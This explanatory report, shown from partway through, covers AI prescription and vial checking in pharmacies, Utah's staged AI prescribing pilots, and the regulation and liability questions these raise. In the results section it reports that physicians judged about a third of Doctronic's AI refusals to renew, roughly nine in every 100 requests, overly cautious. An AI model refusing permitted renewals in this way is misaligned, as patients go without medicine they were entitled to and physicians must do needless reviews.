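|---|---|---|
| Checks everything with the AI's advice in view | 11 to 19 | 10,000 reviews |
| Checks everything first and sees the advice only on disagreement | 11 | 10,000 reviews and about 1,000 second looks |
| Checks only what the AI flags | 19 | 1,080 reviews |
| Leaves decisions to the AI and audits a tenth of its approvals | 10 | 892 reviews, after the fact |

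After seeing the AI's advice, the pharmacist dismisses nine of the 90 correct flags. The AI also leaves ten faulty prescriptions unflagged. If the pharmacist checks these as carefully as before, they find eight, and 11 faulty prescriptions are missed in total. If they assume that unflagged prescriptions are safe, they find none of the ten, and the total rises to 19. Advice can make each review faster. At the pace of the pharmacists in the Shanghai study, 10,000 reviews would take about 390 hours without AI and 190 with it. If some of that saving comes from checking unflagged prescriptions more quickly, the total missed will be closer to 19.

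When the AI's advice appears only if it disagrees with the pharmacist, the pharmacist finds those eight errors before learning whether the AI flagged them. The AI then flags 18 of the 20 errors the pharmacist missed. One assumption behind the table is that the pharmacist sticks to the original decision on nine of them, the same nine flags as before. This is plausible because people tend to dismiss a flag when they cannot see the problem themselves. In Shanghai, the one correct alert that a pharmacist dismissed concerned a prescription that the other pharmacist, working alone, had also passed. This arrangement takes the most work because it saves no time on the first review and most of the second looks are prompted by false alarms.

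Checking only the flagged prescriptions cuts the work to about 42 hours at the slower pace. However, nobody looks at the ten errors the AI didn't flag, and the pharmacist still dismisses nine correct flags. The pharmacist helps only by clearing sound prescriptions that the AI flagged by mistake.

An AI that acts alone misses the fewest errors in this example, because nobody can dismiss its correct flags. But it also refuses 990 sound prescriptions, and those patients must see a doctor or go without their medicine. The audit would include, on average, one of the ten faulty prescriptions the AI approved, possibly after the patient had taken the medicine. In practice, a service would probably refer refused cases to a person, which amounts to checking only the flags and adding an audit. The last stage of both Utah pilots works roughly like this.

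### Flags when errors are rare

Positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real error, depends on the error rate as well as on the AI:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × error rate) ÷ [sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)]

The Shanghai model had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 90%. If 5% of prescriptions are faulty, about 35% of the prescriptions it flags would be faulty (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95)). The next table gives the results for 10,000 prescriptions at four error rates.

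| Faulty prescriptions | Real flags | False flags | All flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2,900 | 710 | 3,610 | 80.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 | 52.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 950 | 1,450 | 34.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 1,090 | 9.2% |

The top row matches the Shanghai sample, where 29% of prescriptions were faulty. Liu and colleagues warn that the rate may be lower in many other clinics, and that more false alarms could lead to alert fatigue.

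As errors become rarer, the pharmacist has fewer flags to review, but a smaller share of them are real errors. The pharmacist has to read about 11 flags to find one real error at a 1% error rate, compared with 1.2 at 29%. At the 1% rate, a pharmacist who dismissed every flag unread would be right 91% of the time.

The arrangement also affects how reliable the AI seems. If 1% of prescriptions contained errors, the Shanghai model would classify about 90% of all prescriptions correctly. A pharmacist who checked everything would see that, but one who saw only the flags would find that 10 in 11 were wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation may do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70%. That research did not concern prescription flags, but it is a reason to expect that staff who see only flags will lose patience with them.

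Higher specificity would help most. If the AI left 99% of sound prescriptions unflagged, a 1% error rate would mean only 99 false flags per 10,000 prescriptions, and half of all flags would point to real errors. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises specificity but misses more errors. Those extra misses are acceptable if a pharmacist still checks the unflagged prescriptions carefully. If nobody does, the pharmacy should accept more false flags to miss fewer errors.

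The 100% sensitivity is also uncertain because the Shanghai sample contained only 62 faulty prescriptions. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 94.2%. At that sensitivity, the model would miss 29 of the 500 faulty prescriptions in a batch of 10,000 with a 5% error rate.

### When two checks multiply their protection

Suppose the AI has sensitivity s₁ and the pharmacist has sensitivity s₂. If they miss errors independently, and the pharmacy stops every prescription that either of them questions, the share of errors that both miss is:

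Joint misses = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

If two checks have sensitivities of 90% and 80% and miss errors independently, together they miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of errors, or two in 100. Alone, the first would miss 10 in 100 and the second 20.

The formula fails if the pharmacist and the AI find the same cases difficult, as is likely with two strengths of the same tablet, which both people and image models confuse. The second factor should then be the share of the AI's misses that the pharmacist also misses. If that share is 50% instead of 20%, five errors in 100 get through, and if it is 100%, ten get through and the pharmacist adds nothing. A second language model would probably add less protection than its sensitivity suggests, because it would review the same incomplete record and may have been trained on similar text. A check that uses different information, such as a barcode scan alongside a photograph,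 is more likely to be independent.

A pharmacy can test whether the AI and a pharmacist miss the same errors by giving both of them 100 prescriptions with known errors and recording their answers separately. If the AI misses 10 and the pharmacist misses 20, they should miss about two of the same prescriptions by chance. If they miss six or seven of the same ones, they share a weakness, and the pharmacy can look at those cases to see what it is.

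The formula also fails if the pharmacist can overrule the AI. Errors then get through in a second way, when the AI flags them correctly and the pharmacist dismisses the flag. If d is the share of correct flags that the pharmacist dismisses, the total is:

Errors missed = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + s₁ × d

If the pharmacist dismisses 10% of correct flags, the result is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.11. Dismissed flags account for nine of the 11 errors missed per 100. Raising the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would prevent only half a missed error per 100, while halving the number of dismissed correct flags would prevent 4.5.

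One way to do this is to have a colleague confirm each dismissal. In the example with 10,000 prescriptions, that would add about 1,000 reviews, because the pharmacist also dismisses the false flags. A pharmacy could limit the rule to drugs for which an error is most dangerous.

### Safeguards for unflagged prescriptions

If pharmacists review only flagged prescriptions, the pharmacy needs another way to find out what the AI misses. The most direct way is a random audit, in which a pharmacist fully reviews a sample of unflagged prescriptions. The auditor should not know which prescriptions the AI passed, since knowing could influence their judgment. Mixing flagged prescriptions into the sample would hide the AI's decisions.

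Audits of unflagged prescriptions need to be large. In the example, ten of the 8,920 unflagged prescriptions contain errors, and an audit of 300 would have a 71% chance of finding none of them. Finding none would show only that the error rate among unflagged prescriptions is probably below 1%, which still allows for up to 89 missed errors. Since the AI correctly flagged 90, the pharmacy could not rule out that the AI was missing about half of all errors.

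Planted test errors, which pharmacists suggested for the Michigan software, give more information for the same effort. Staff should count separately how many the AI flags and how many the pharmacist then stops, because a pharmacist who sees only flagged prescriptions cannot catch a planted error that the AI misses. But staff can plant only errors they have thought of, while a random audit can also reveal unexpected ones, such as a new product that the software confuses with an old one.

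A pharmacy can also require a person to review every prescription for certain drugs, such as methotrexate and insulin, regardless of the AI's output. If these drugs make up 3% of prescriptions, the rule adds at most 300 reviews per 10,000 prescriptions. But the rule applies only when the dangerous drug is the one on record. If a technician puts methotrexate tablets in a vial labelled as folic acid, the software treats the vial as low-risk.

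Finally, the AI can refer cases to a person when it is unsure. This depends on how well the model measures its own uncertainty, and the Michigan image model was highly confident about the misfills it wrongly approved. A more dependable rule is to refer cases where information is missing, as the Shanghai software does with any drug it cannot find in its database. The drug may not have been added, it may have been coded wrongly, or the prescription may use a brand name while the database lists the drug under another name. The study did not test this safeguard because the database covered all 213 prescriptions. The database holds only some of the hospital's drugs, so referrals would be more common in daily use.

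### Utah's pilots remove the physician in stages

Utah temporarily waives certain rules for companies testing AI in its regulatory sandbox. An AI service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions under this programme since January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms that they live in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4.

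According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the AI must check for new side effects, interactions and allergies, and whether the medicine still works. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new one or change the treatment. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician. The pilot excludes controlled substances and, Fortune (2026) reports, injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD, so the AI does not handle some of the riskiest medicines.

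In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that goes further by letting Nolla Health use AI to start patients on acne treatment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with an app, which produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*).

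Both pilots begin with a physician approving everything and end with a physician checking samples.

| Physician's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a random sample | 10% | 10% each month |

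During Nolla's first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions and every case that the AI referred or that involved a side effect. Bruce describes this sample as weekly, but it is monthly according to the company announcement that Lund quotes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's 10% sampling begins in the second phase, but the state's letter requires a clinician to review each prescription in that phase soon after it is issued.

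Nolla has to spend at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second. To move on, it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's counts apply to each group of medicines separately, which is a sensible precaution because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence about antidepressants.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the renewal pilot to be suspended immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the head of the board said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which is true only of the first phase. In its *Letter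 to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

A pharmacist still receives each prescription and can ask for a physician to review it. After the first phase, the pharmacist may be the only person who looks at a renewal and can stop it before the patient gets the medicine. If the pharmacy reviews only what its own AI flags, the patient could receive a faulty renewal that nobody has checked.

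### Results of the renewal pilot

Doctronic told Fortune at the launch that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Agreement was lower in the results of the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

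The 97% agreement rate is generous. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A system with Doctronic's results would meet Nolla's 95% target if Utah counted agreement this way, but not if it counted only the first physician's answer.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected, so they could notice a wrong conclusion but would have struggled to notice a missing fact. Nonalgorithmic cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and others, who found no public evidence that the system can see patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. If a patient's latest test shows that the dose is too high and neither the AI nor the physician sees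 it, both will wrongly approve the renewal. Their agreement is then weak evidence of safety, because the two checks are not independent.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of these refusals, about nine in every 100 requests, were overly cautious. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare physicians some needless reviews, but the AI might also approve some requests it now correctly refuses.

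After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Later figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic presents data that journalists obtained from the state, covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there was a safety concern and both physicians disagreed with the AI. That would be 0.6% even if they had reviewed all 2,317 requests, and more than 2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed.

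Doctronic reports no adverse events. This is consistent with the 13 concerns, because physicians may have stopped those renewals, and an unsuitable medicine may take months to cause harm. The company's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review its data.

The pilot has also moved slowly. According to Perrone, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to automate them soon. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 in each group, at most two groups could have reached 250 by September.

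### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 patients and find no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the AI makes an error with a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 patients is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out a rate when that chance is below 5%, so seeing no errors in 100 patients leaves any rate up to about 3% possible. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing three by the number of cases.

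| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase, per group) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases, per group) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the medicine. It may be acceptable for an acne cream that causes a rash if wrongly prescribed. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, it would mean up to 60 dangerous prescriptions in every 10,000. Nolla describes acne treatment as low-risk, which makes it a reasonable place to start. But 500 acne patients would be far too few to justify the same freedom with methotrexate.

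If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets its 95% threshold, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Meeting the condition of no serious adverse events is also limited evidence of safety. If one patient in 500 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among 500 patients in the first two stages. A four-week stage may end before a slow side effect appears.

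The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the AI stays the same. If a company tunes its system after the 250th case, the first 250 cases are evidence about a different version, and the count should at least partly start again. The same applies when the service adds medicines. Doctronic hopes to extend its list to injectables, and Utah has since approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the 190 original medicines low-risk but warns that such expansion can happen quickly.

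Once physicians review only a sample, they learn about errors slowly. Suppose Nolla treats 300 new patients a month and the AI makes a mistake with three of them. A 10% sample has a 27% chance of including at least one of these mistakes each month. Over a year, the chance rises to 98%, but by then 36 patients would have received a faulty prescription, and the samples would have missed about 32 of them.

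## What law and professional bodies require, and who is responsible

Two kinds of law apply when a pharmacy uses AI to check medicines. Product law, mainly the law on medical devices, covers the software and its developer. Professional and negligence law covers the pharmacist and the pharmacy, who have a duty to give the patient the right medicine whatever tools they use. In Britain, organisations that defend pharmacists and doctors fear that their members will be held responsible for software failures that product law does not cover.

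### Which medication software the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws and that an independent body must assess before sale. The Medical Device Regulation, one of those laws, puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an independent assessment.

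In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it does not act on the patient's body. Most software that reviews prescriptions therefore counts as a medical device. MedAware's alerts and the Shanghai team's language model do similar work, so both would probably be high-risk in the EU.

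An image model that checks filled vials is harder to classify. It has no patient data and recommends no treatment. If it is not a medical device, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply, although it may be the last check before the patient gets the medicine.

A general-purpose language model is not a medical device unless its developer offers it for medical use. But under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that gives such a model a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment. A hospital that turns a chatbot into a prescription checker could therefore become its legal "provider", with duties that few pharmacies could manage.

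An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Medication software that counts as a medical device is high-risk through product law, so the duties apply to it from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. The duties could also shrink before they take effect, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the part of the Act under which the duties apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation already requires developers to provide clinical evidence and report serious incidents.

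### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do, with an example of how each might work in a pharmacy.

| Ability required by Article 14 | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The pharmacist knows which tablets the model confuses |
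| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes misfills that the AI wrongly approved |
| Interpret the output correctly | The pharmacist knows that low confidence is a reason to open the vial |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The pharmacist can reject a vial that the AI approved |
| Interrupt the system | Staff can switch the tool off and check by hand |

Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. It requires people to check every result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm each match. A pharmacy whose pharmacists see only flagged prescriptions could therefore comply, provided national pharmacy law allows this.

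Article 26 also requires the hospital or pharmacy to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a pharmacist who can override the system has little freedom to do so if a manager questions every rejected vial.

### When the FDA regulates decision support

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions below. The second and third columns are an interpretation, not FDA decisions.

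| Condition | Language model reviewing prescriptions | Image model checking vials |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Met | Unclear |
| It works with medical information, such as patient records or drug labels | Met | Doubtful |
| It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Met if a pharmacist decides | Doubtful |
| The professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations | Depends on the design | Probably met, since the pharmacist can look at the pills |

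The fourth condition is the most demanding for a language model. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how they validated it, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on its recommendation. A tool that shows the relevant passage of the package insert comes much closer to meeting this condition than one that reports only that an order is unusual. The professional also needs time to review the recommendation, which an alarm that goes off seconds before an injection, like the one from the operating-room camera, does not allow.

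The previous guidance, from 2022, generally did not exempt software from device rules if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This would help the maker of a tool that tells the pharmacist to change methotrexate from daily to weekly.

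The FDA's examples of medical images are scans and photographs of the body, but it also counts ordinary pictures that software analyses for a medical purpose. It is debatable whether checking tablets against a label is a medical purpose. If it isn't, the image model may not be a device, in which case it would not need the exemption. The developer can ask the FDA to decide.

Exempt software can reach pharmacies without the FDA examining its accuracy, so pharmacies have to ask for the developer's test results or run their own tests. An AI that issues prescriptions by itself, as Utah's pilots eventually allow, does not qualify for this exemption because no professional reviews its recommendation first.

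State pharmacy boards decide who may do the final check. Most require a pharmacist to take responsibility for it, although some let trained technicians check each other's work in certain settings. Texas already lets community pharmacies use an automated checking device to confirm that a prescription has the right drug, strength and label for the right patient. A pharmacist must still check either the finished product, or both the prepackaged stock used to fill it and each new prescription. The rule was written for automated dispensing in general, but it shows how a board could accept an AI check without removing the pharmacist.

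### The UK's rules are still changing

Medication software that counts as a medical device in the UK comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers have themselves placed many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class. As a result, regulators know little about the risks and benefits of these products, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

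The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent panel set up by the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), proposed a new framework on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Pharmacies must still follow the existing rules until ministers and regulators change them, because the government's acceptance does not make the recommendations law.

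The Commission wants new models to start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation if they perform well in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product is in use. HTN reports that some Class I software may also need more than self-registration before use.

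The Commission wants health departments to create a toolbox to help providers such as hospitals and pharmacies assess whether they are ready for a particular AI product. It also says that a contract between a manufacturer and a provider should set out the risk controls each will supply, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility once the tool is in use. The recommendations could also bring better training and clearer information about each tool, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

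The Commission recommends more regular performance reports from manufacturers, fines for those that break the law, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices. The public would also be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents.

The pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, has not gone as far. On 17 September 2026, it and other health regulators committed to developing "high-level principles" on professionals' use of AI (Bone, *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*, 2026). The Council's general standards already require pharmacists to use their professional judgement and to speak up when things go wrong, and they require pharmacy owners to manage the risks of their services. A pharmacist who believes the AI is wrong therefore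 has a professional duty to overrule it.

The Pharmacists' Defence Association, a union that also insures its members, published its own AI guidance on 24 August. It says it wants neither to promote nor to discourage AI, which it believes raises new professional, clinical, legal and practical questions (Marshall, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*, 2026). Despite the additional guidance, it is still unclear who is responsible for what. *The Pharmaceutical Journal* says it called for clarity more than 18 months before the Commission did (Marshall, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, 2026).

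### Records, training and reporting

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, gives more detailed advice on keeping evidence. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* is for NHS bodies, but a high-street pharmacy would need much the same records to defend a claim. The next table compares this advice with the AI Act and the FDA's guidance on exempt software.

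| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA guidance, exempt software | NHS Resolution guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Developer tests accuracy and states it in the instructions | Developer describes its data and validation | Organisation monitors the tool for declining performance |
| Records | Hospital or pharmacy keeps automatic logs for at least six months | – | Which tool and version staff used, and why they followed or overrode its advice |
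| Training | Overseers need suitable training and competence | – | How to use the tool, its limits and its risks |
| Incidents | Hospital or pharmacy alerts the developer and authorities | – | Report to the MHRA if the tool is a medical device, and report potential claims early |
| Override | Overseer can disregard or reverse any output | Professional does not rely primarily on the advice | Clinician checks the result before acting on it |

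Six months would be too short a time to keep logs for a negligence claim in England, where an adult usually has three years to sue after learning of the injury. The version number matters because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time of a claim, and nobody could reproduce what the pharmacist saw without the old version.

Recording the reasons for every decision would take too long. In an average US community pharmacy, a one-minute note on each prescription would take about 20 hours a week. A pharmacy could instead have the software log every result and how long the pharmacist viewed it, and ask for a written reason only when the pharmacist overrules a rejection, which is when the earlier estimates suggest most misfills would get through.

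Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A pharmacist can do this for an occasional difficult case, but could hardly do it for every prescription.

### When a pharmacist accepts an AI-approved misfill

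Suppose a technician in an English pharmacy puts the heart drug amiodarone in a vial labelled allopurinol, a gout drug. The image model confuses the two, as the Michigan group's first model often did, and reports a match. The pharmacist accepts the vial, and the patient takes the wrong tablets for several weeks before being admitted to hospital with a dangerously slow heartbeat.

No reported English case settles who would pay. The best guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published in July 2026. It concludes that existing English law can deal with most such disputes, but it is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton point out. The AI cannot be liable because it has no legal personality.

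The patient may not need to prove anything about the AI, because a technician put the wrong drug in the vial and an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work. NHS Resolution expects claims to be made against the NHS organisation far more often than the developer, and a patient of a high-street pharmacy would probably also sue the business first. The AI matters more when the pharmacist, employer and supplier argue over who is to blame and who should pay.

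Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a court would consider whether a responsible body of pharmacists would have acted as the pharmacist did. Since the later case of Bolitho, that body's opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. A pharmacist who examined the photograph and saw only plain white tablets with the imprints hidden might have a defence, but one who clicked "accept" without looking probably would not. Clyde & Co add that professionals who do not understand the tool well enough will struggle to show that they used reasonable care.

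The patient must also prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. Pharmacists in the Michigan trial caught most misfills without AI, which suggests that a competent check would usually have caught the error. But with tablets this similar, pharmacists might catch fewer than half of the errors. A claim based on a careless look at the photograph might then fail. The claim could succeed if the court decided that a competent pharmacist would have opened the vial, because the imprint would have identified the tablets.

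A dispensing error can be a criminal offence in Britain. Since 2018, pharmacists in registered pharmacies have had a defence for mistakes, which generally requires them to tell the patient promptly once they discover the error. The defence does not protect someone who deliberately disregards patient safety. It should cover a pharmacist who honestly misreads a photograph, but might not cover one who habitually approves vials without looking at them. The regulator can separately investigate the pharmacist's fitness to practise, whether or not anyone sues.

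The employer can be at fault for its own decisions about software, staffing and training, as well as liable for its staff's negligence. An NHS trust also owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution's scheme covers the trust's staff even if they used AI in an unapproved way, but it does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. High-street pharmacies arrange their own insurance. Many of their pharmacists are self-employed locums, and the business is less certain to be liable for a locum's negligence than for an employee's.

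Much would depend on what the records show.

| Evidence | Whose position it weakens most |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist approved the vial before the photograph had loaded | Pharmacist, and the employer through them |
| The supplier had warned about the two products, but the pharmacy did not tell its staff | Employer |
| The supplier knew about the confusion and kept quiet | Supplier |
| The pharmacist reported similar errors, and the manager took no action | Employer |

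### Why the supplier may be hard to reach

A patient who sues under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It is unclear whether software on its own meets the Act's definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggest that a chatbot probably does not, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might. By the same reasoning, a dispensing robot with a built-in image model could be a product, but the same model sold as an online subscription might not be.

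The pharmacy can try to recover some of the money from the supplier. The surest way is a contract in which the supplier agrees to cover such losses. NHS Resolution advises organisations to insist on this term and to check that the manufacturer has enough insurance. Without one, the pharmacy would have to use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a court divide the damages between parties. If the damages were £100,000 and the court found the supplier 30% responsible, the pharmacy would recover £30,000. But the Act applies only if the supplier is also liable to the patient, so the pharmacy would recover nothing under it if the software does not count as a product and the supplier was not negligent.

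The supplier of a pill checker would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a misfill, since the software is sold to prevent misfills. The developer of a general-purpose model could make that argument more easily. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce believes such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A pharmacy that builds its own prescription checker on one of these models may therefore have nobody to share liability with.

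The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. The professional's liability still depends on national law. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (Comité de Bioética de España, 2026) presents the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian ethics councils' discussion of that law, country by country. In England, the Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product, but any change could take years.

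Avoiding AI might not protect a pharmacist from liability either. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an effective system for finding tumours and cannot give a logical reason. This argument is weaker in pharmacy because image checkers for pills are not yet standard enough. But a pharmacist who has an image checker and overrules a correct rejection is in a much weaker position, because the log will contain the warning.

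### Should a pharmacist have the last word?

In a Royal College of Pharmacy survey published on 1 July 2026, almost three-quarters of respondents said AI in pharmacy gave them some cause for concern, yet 49% felt positive about it (Krol, *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*, 2026). At least a fifth must therefore have felt both. The 49% was only 69 people, so about 140 people responded, out of more than 60,000 registered pharmacists in Great Britain. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

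The Royal College's president, Tase Oputu, says in the MHRA's September announcement that AI must support professional judgement, not replace it. Participants at a meeting described by Harvard Medical School recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for patient care, but they also wanted AI companies to accept part of the liability if their tools cause harm. In workshops with 78 members of the public, the Health Foundation found that accuracy was their top priority and that they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI.

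This position has good practical reasons behind it. A pharmacist can open the vial, call the prescriber, or notice that a patient collecting gout tablets has never had gout. A named professional also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation. If no individual had to approve the medicine, a pharmacy under financial pressure would find it easier to drop the check altogether.

The opposing argument is that a person can formally make the final decision without having much control. Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned in October 2026 that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, 2026). The term describes people who take the blame when a system they do not control fails. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors,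 makes the same complaint about product law, arguing that clinicians may bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system because AI is not clearly a product (New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*).

The pharmacist cannot inspect the network's millions of internal numbers or know which photographs were missing from its training data. Lack of time is equally a problem, because if software saves a few seconds per vial and the employer responds by raising the daily target, the pharmacist loses the time needed to question the software's decisions. The pharmacist would still be responsible for each approval, even though the Michigan trial suggests that people sometimes accept a misfill the AI has approved.

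The term "liability sink" somewhat exaggerates the pharmacist's financial risk, because the employer or an insurer usually pays the damages, and NHS staff have cover through their organisation. But neither an employer nor an insurer can take the pharmacist's place in a disciplinary hearing, and a long investigation can damage a career even if it ends without a sanction. Self-employed locums have the most reason to worry because they may lack an employer's protection and often have no say in which software the pharmacy uses.

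The two sides partly agree. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best control the risk. The Commission likewise accepted that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, and Medical Protection does not ask for doctors to lose the final decision. Patient Safety Learning reports that most respondents to the Commission's call for evidence did not want accountability to rest with one person or institution.

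Each party could therefore be responsible for what it controls. The pharmacist would be responsible for ignoring a visible imprint or a clear warning. The employer would be responsible for staffing, training and testing the tool on the medicines the pharmacy dispenses, and the supplier for any confusion between medicines that it knew about or should have found. English negligence law can already divide blame in roughly this way, but the supplier's share is the hardest to enforce. Medical Protection criticised the Commission for making no specific recommendation on product liability. Until product liability law changes, a pharmacy's best protection is the contract it signs before installing the software, which individual pharmacists usually have no part in negotiating.
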